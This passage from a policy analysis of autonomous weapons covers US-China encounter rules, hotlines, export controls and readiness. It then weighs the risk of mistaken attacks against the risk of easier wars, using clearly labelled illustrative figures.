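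Shugart doubts that such measures would last through a full crisis between the United States and China, because both would want to use drones for moves that fall short of an attack. Under his draft, either side could suspend any measure at any time, except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft. So the rules could make a chance encounter less likely to start a crisis, but leaders could not rely on them during one.

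Pedrozo opposed a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement, in part because fisheries patrols, trawlers and cargo ships did most of the harassing, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. Drones create the same loophole because a contractor can operate them for a navy. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but American forces counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of their aircraft between 2021 and 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Rules prevent accidents between forces that want to avoid them, but China wanted the American aircraft to leave.

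### Hotlines and the talks of 2025 and 2026

A hotline lets a government explain a malfunction before its rival retaliates, but hotlines are hard to keep open. Beijing suspended its line to Washington in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A high-level channel between the American and Russian militaries lapsed in autumn 2021, a few months before the invasion of Ukraine, and the two sides did not agree to reopen it until February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). Shugart thinks China treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour. If so, contact would be lost when it is most needed.

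Contact between the American and Chinese militaries has nevertheless grown. Their defence ministers agreed in October 2025 to set up military channels. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and reviewed the rules for encounters, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). They did so again in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report from Chinese state media. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments are preparing a memorandum on the subject.

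At their September summit, the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign network or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. It could help with drones only if the two governments decided to include them. CNAS (2026) had suggested in May that the governments discuss what to do when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with one from the other.

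In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the AI talks to remain a modest exchange of technical advice rather than become arms control. That probably makes the talks easier to sustain, but it also means they will not limit what either side builds.

### Export controls

If fewer governments could obtain the technology, fewer could attack cheaply. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement set up in 1987, was meant to restrict exports of missiles and large drones. It did little to stop armed drones from spreading, because China, which is not a member, sold them to countries that the United States had turned down.

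Autonomy is harder still to control, because drones such as the V-Bat run on computers far less powerful than those the American chip limits cover. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the V-Bat's chip uses a manufacturing process from 2018, and that a Chinese company already advertises a more advanced one. Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a small Nvidia computer of the kind hobbyists can buy. A limit low enough to cover such parts would also cover the computers in many civilian robots.

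Restrictions on people can backfire. During the early Cold War the United States forced out the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's rocket programme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think protecting trained military models and the data used to train them is more practical, because good pictures of enemy vehicles are scarcer than chips.

Controls could still delay a large programme or make it more expensive, and a few years' delay may matter in a dispute. But in the bargaining model, controls that stopped only weak states from getting these weapons would make war more likely.

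### Deterrence through readiness

The other measures restrain the side that owns the weapons. The dissertation published by RAND in 2026 instead recommends improving American prospects of winning and making mobilisation cheaper, which would deter a rival from attacking a smaller country.

During the Cold War, the United States stored tanks and other equipment in West Germany and practised flying in the soldiers to use them. Drones could speed up such a deployment further by carrying supplies or guarding ports. A country can make these preparations without a treaty, so there is no compliance to verify, but its rival has to see them and find them credible. A rival can easily see stockpiles and exercises but would struggle to judge the quality of secret software.

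A force that can rescue an ally quickly can also attack quickly, so a rival may respond by building up its own forces or by striking before the American ones are ready. Better odds of winning could also tempt an American president to attack. Choosing equipment that is most useful for defence, such as air defences based in the threatened country, would reduce these dangers.

A government could follow both this advice and the proposal to keep soldiers beside the machines, though the two seem to conflict. It could use uncrewed ships and aircraft to move soldiers to an ally quickly and cheaply. Keeping its promise to help would then cost less, but its soldiers would still die in a war of conquest.

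### Which measures need a rival's consent

| Measure | Who has to agree | What happens if rivals stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers alongside machines | One government | It loses soldiers that its rivals might not |
| Public reports and legislative votes | One legislature | It gives up some secrecy and speed |
| Caps on numbers | All the main rivals | Hardly anyone would accept a cap |
| Off-limits areas | The states that operate there | The area stays open to their machines |
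| Ban on targeting people | Any group of states | Members face weapons they have given up |
| Rules for encounters | Two rivals | One side can follow them but not rely on them |
| Export controls | The main suppliers | Buyers turn to another seller |
| Readiness to defend an ally | A government and its ally | The rival may arm in response |

Domestic measures are the easiest to begin, and they affect the decision to use force. They would do the most good in the countries with the most powerful forces, whose governments least need anyone else's permission. A rule for a border or a strait requires agreement only among the states that send drones there, so India and Pakistan could adopt one without waiting for the United States or Russia.

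For encounters at sea, Shugart recommends that the United States first declare, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, how its uncrewed systems will behave. It would then negotiate small changes to its existing agreements with China. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of rules for ships and aircraft, developed in a similar way. China opposed early versions because their wording suggested that they might be legally binding, but in 2014, about a decade after the code was first proposed, China accepted it along with the United States and Russia.

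## How should governments weigh the two risks?

A government can rarely pursue every measure at once. Money spent on testing cannot also pay for patrols in a disputed strait, and diplomats who insist on a clause about reliability may have little goodwill left for one about escalation. Few published analyses directly compare the risk of mistaken attacks with the risk that wars become easier to start. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025), a Swedish organisation, calls a lower threshold for war a serious risk, but lists it alongside unreliable software and breaches of humanitarian law. Most analysts show which risk they prioritise through what they recommend.

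### The case for preventing accidents first

Mistaken attacks have killed people, and official inquiries have traced many of the causes. An armed force can correct those causes without a rival's consent, and it is in its own interest to do so.

Scharre makes a similar argument in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He thinks militaries need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended, not because autonomy is inherently unethical. He thinks the loss of trust after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 was even more damaging than the shootdowns themselves, because American forces effectively did without the Patriot for the rest of the invasion. He also compares two cyber weapons. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine, had no such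 safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage worldwide.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also puts reliability and human oversight first. The group wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is very little time, given that the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the software's mistake. The exceptions would probably cover Patriot batteries anyway.

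The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, more directly addresses what went wrong in 2003. It would require the Pentagon to check regularly that operators can identify targets by hand, a skill that had declined among Patriot officers. It would also let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

The weakest premise in this argument is that accidents are bad for every military. Losing a jet certainly harms an armed force, but a mistaken strike on a foreign farmer's lorry may do it no harm, especially if nobody investigates. Self-interest therefore gives armed forces much more reason to protect their pilots than to protect civilians.

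### The case for preventing easier wars first

A single war can kill far more people than all known mistaken attacks by air defence systems combined. Better engineering does not remove the temptation to start a war and may even increase it.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends that donors focus on strategic risks such as great-power war and nuclear instability, which could kill millions or even billions of people. Its 2022 *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* says that the largest campaign groups concentrate on humanitarian harm, so strategic dangers attract little money and few researchers. Founders Pledge doubts that a treaty banning the weapons is the most achievable remedy, and prefers confidence-building measures among the states most likely to use them.

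However, "strategic risk" is broader than structural risk. Founders Pledge's use of the term includes automation bias and accidents that lead to escalation. A donor could therefore fully follow its advice by funding research on how to keep a malfunction from starting a war.

A bigger problem with the appeal to scale is that it combines the death toll of one kind of war with the increased likelihood of another. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* cites a claim that most of the risk facing humanity comes from hot or cold wars between great powers. But the bargaining theory predicts more war mainly when a strong state confronts a weak neighbour, and such wars usually kill far fewer people than a great-power war would.

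Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe. They still think the spread of these weapons would make such a catastrophe more likely, and that governing the weapons successfully would be good practice for governing more advanced AI.

### The case for treating them together

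Scharre's earlier paper, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), makes it harder to treat accidents as a separate risk, because he traces the effects of rushed testing past accidents to unintended escalation.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may overinvest in these weapons for fear of falling behind, because they do not know how much the weapons will matter in battle. Governments may even look for a conflict in which to test them. This would make poor knowledge of a weapon's reliability a cause of war. The researchers propose one set of rules for all weapons that depend on machine learning and help to choose or attack targets, whether or not a person approves each attack.

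A false alarm in 1983 shows how closely the two risks can be connected. The Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it about as likely as not that the attack was real. But he knew the system was new, and an attack with only five missiles made no strategic sense to him, so he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Scharre, who retells the story in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. The false alarm was an accident, but it was so dangerous because each superpower feared that the other might strike first.

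Ministers who know that the causes interact still have to decide what to fund. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* offers a more practical division, between measures that make a military crisis involving AI less likely and measures that limit the damage if one happens. A hotline, for example, can limit the damage whether the crisis began with a software fault or a reckless order.

### An illustration with invented numbers

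Suppose that mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons kill 200 people a year, and that the weapons raise the annual chance of a particular war from 1% to 1.1%. On average, that means one additional war every thousand years. If the war would kill 100,000 people, the added risk of war causes 100 expected deaths a year, half as many as the accidents cause. If it would kill a million, the added risk causes 1,000, five times as many as the accidents.

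The table gives the added expected deaths per year for other increases. All the figures are illustrative.

| Rise in the yearly chance of war | War killing 100,000 | War killing 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| By a fiftieth (1% to 1.02%) | 20 | 200 |
| By a tenth (1% to 1.1%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| By a fifth (1% to 1.2%) | 200 | 2,000 |

For a war that would kill a million people, the risk that autonomous weapons make war easier to start exceeds the risk of accidents once the weapons raise the chance of that war by more than 2%. None of the surveys or wargames described so far could detect an increase that small.

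Autonomous weapons might also make war less likely, because some of them help defenders. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they make the million-death war 10% more likely and a 40% chance that they make it 10% less likely. On average, the war is then 2% more likely, and the expected added deaths fall from 1,000 a year to 200, the same as the deaths from accidents.

The figure for accidents is no more certain, because soldiers and older weapons also attack the wrong targets. If they would have killed 300 people a year by mistake in the same operations, autonomous weapons save 100 lives a year. If they would have killed 50, autonomous weapons cause 150 more deaths a year.

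Accidents may also cause some of the added risk of war. Suppose there are 20 mistaken attacks a year and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting the million-death war. Mistakes alone would then account for the whole rise from 1% to 1.1%, and better target recognition might be the best way to prevent war.

Spending on the larger risk does not always save more lives. Suppose again that accidents kill 200 people a year and that the added danger of war causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. Testing that prevented half of the mistaken attacks would save 100 lives a year. A hotline that removed a twentieth of the added danger of war would save 50, so at equal cost the government should pay for the testing first. If the hotline removed a fifth of the danger, it would save 200 lives and should come first. A government therefore needs to estimate how much each measure would achieve, which is at least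 as hard as estimating the size of the risks.

### Five criteria

| Criterion | Mistaken attacks | Easier wars |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually a few deaths, hundreds if an airliner is hit; a fleet-wide error could be worse | Thousands to millions of deaths |
| Strength of evidence | Inquiries into real shootdowns, mostly by air defence systems | Models, surveys, small experiments and officials' recollections, mostly about piloted drones |
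| Tractability | One armed force can test and train by itself | One country can require votes and reports; limits on weapons need rivals |
| Reversibility | Engineers can repair a fault and commanders can ground a fleet, but the dead stay dead | Nobody can undo a war, and few states give up useful weapons |
| Attention so far | Most of the Geneva text and the Pentagon's rules | Introductory clauses, researchers and a few donors |

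Past arms control is weaker evidence than it seems that governments can limit military AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for software. Although Fujimoto and Benz put escalation and arms control at the top of their agenda, they conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI and suggest that confidence-building measures may work better for now than agreed limits.

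*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the drone war in Ukraine. It argues that governments could not restrain remotely piloted drones and will do worse with autonomous ones, because checking compliance would require inspecting secret targeting software. But restraint is hardest in a war for national survival, so the failure in Ukraine tells us little about whether two neighbours at peace could agree to keep drones away from a border.

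Governments have reason to act early on both risks because each becomes harder to reduce once the weapons are in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people's jobs and contracts come to depend on weapons programmes, that armed forces come to rely on the weapons they have in the field, and that doctrine adapts to those weapons. Designing a drone with a way to recall it is fairly cheap, but adding one to thousands of finished drones costs much more. Limits on numbers also become harder to impose over time, and each government waits for its rivals to act first. Human Rights Watch and its partners made a similar appeal ahead of the November conference, urging states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

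At first sight, there is a case for extra work on structural risk because it has received less attention. As described by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the two-tier approach in the Geneva talks deals with unlawful weapons and limits on the rest, not with the decision to go to war. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, part of a project that began with a $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. That is one person's impression, but the size of the grant also suggests that the field is small.

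However, a problem may be neglected because it is hard. Governments have also discussed accident risk more than they have acted on it. Delegations in Geneva removed the reference to reliability from their text, and the Pentagon cut its testing office.

### Objections to choosing between them

Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient because it already binds commanders who use autonomous weapons. These weapons might also spare people, since machines feel no fear or anger. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that some therefore argue it would be ethically problematic to restrict autonomous weapons if they killed fewer innocent people than human-controlled ones. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes warning systems that detect passing civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack.

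The Belfer Center's example supports this argument less than it seems to, because the warning system doesn't have to be part of a weapon that picks its own targets and could equally stop a drone pilot from firing. The broader claim, that machines would kill fewer innocent people, depends on error-rate data that nobody has, and it doesn't settle whether there would be more attacks. Existing law forbids aggression, but the worry is that easier war will make governments more tempted to break or stretch that law.

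Other people object to machines killing human beings whatever the consequences. The ICRC says it has long urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines" (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Congress in a letter that the most consequential judgment in war must remain a human act. Ethicists who hold this view say that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity and that nobody bears proper moral responsibility for the resulting death.

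For someone who believes this, the illustrative figures are irrelevant, because a weapon that killed half as many civilians would still be wrong. Grey and Segerie note the usual reply, that people already delegate such decisions to air defence systems, and that insisting on human control might keep consciences clean while more people die. A defender of the principle can answer that a battery firing at missiles isn't choosing a person to kill, but that answer fails if the battery mistakes a crewed jet for a missile.

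The principle provides clear guidance on weapons that target people but much less on machines that target radars or other drones, although those could still make an invasion cheaper. Its supporters also tend to argue from consequences. The letter to Congress, for example, warns of avoidable civilian deaths and uncontrolled escalation.

### Acting on weak evidence

Opponents of new limits can fairly say that there is little evidence that autonomous weapons make war easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz similarly writes that the evidence for an empirical assessment of AI in nuclear systems is lacking, and that awareness of the dangers might make leaders more careful. He also describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does. A rule written in such a period might address dangers that exist mainly in marketing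 claims.

Predictions of harm can be early, too. In Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, from 2026, the charity looks back at a forecast it had cited of the chance that someone would carry out an autonomous assassination by 2025. Nobody had done so by the deadline. (One such outcome does not show that the forecast was bad, since an event with a 30% chance usually fails to happen.)

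Wars are rare, so governments that wait for better evidence would learn slowly. Suppose researchers compare disputes in which one side has autonomous weapons with similar disputes in which neither does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yearly risk of war from 1% to 1.1%, they would need about 160,000 dispute-years in each group, or 1,600 years with 100 disputes in each. They could detect a doubling of the risk, from 1% to 2%, in about 23 years. Waiting could therefore rule out a very large effect within a generation, but it could not settle in that time whether the risk rises by a tenth, which was enough in the illustration to outweigh the accidents. Governments would learn more, and sooner, from experiments with officers and officials.

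Delay also makes a technology harder to control, a problem Clarke and Whittlestone discuss as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, when changing its course is still cheap, and by the time people understand them, change is difficult and expensive. Meanwhile, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved provisions in June that stress human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. A legislature that votes for wider use while postponing the question of whether these weapons make war easier is not neutral on that question.

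The opposite claim, that a possible catastrophe justifies action, needs as much care. Grey and Segerie write that some researchers prioritize unlikely but irreversible disasters because humanity could not learn from them afterwards. But they use "catastrophic" only for harm on the scale of about a tenth of the world's population, and only a nuclear war or one comparably vast would reach that scale. This argument therefore supports keeping people in control of nuclear weapons much more directly than it supports limiting drones that hunt tanks.

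A possible catastrophe can also justify opposite policies. A minister in a small country next to Russia could argue that going without autonomous weapons might mean losing the country, which would be just as hard to reverse. Advocates of restrictions have to show that these would make war less likely. Export controls that stopped only weak states, for example, might make it more likely.

When the evidence is weak, governments have better reason to take small, reversible steps than to do nothing. If the fear that autonomous weapons make war easier to start proves exaggerated, a government that has set up a hotline, published reports on its drone strikes or agreed on rules for encounters at sea has lost little and can stop. Giving up a whole class of weapons may mean losing a great deal, so a government needs stronger evidence before doing so, or rivals who do the same. The same reasoning supports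 testing, which is worthwhile if it finds even a few serious faults.

Agreements between rivals take longer to prepare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that they require a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, as evidence that rivals sometimes reach such agreements. In 2019, before the wars in Ukraine and Iran, they advised starting during a period of relative calm.
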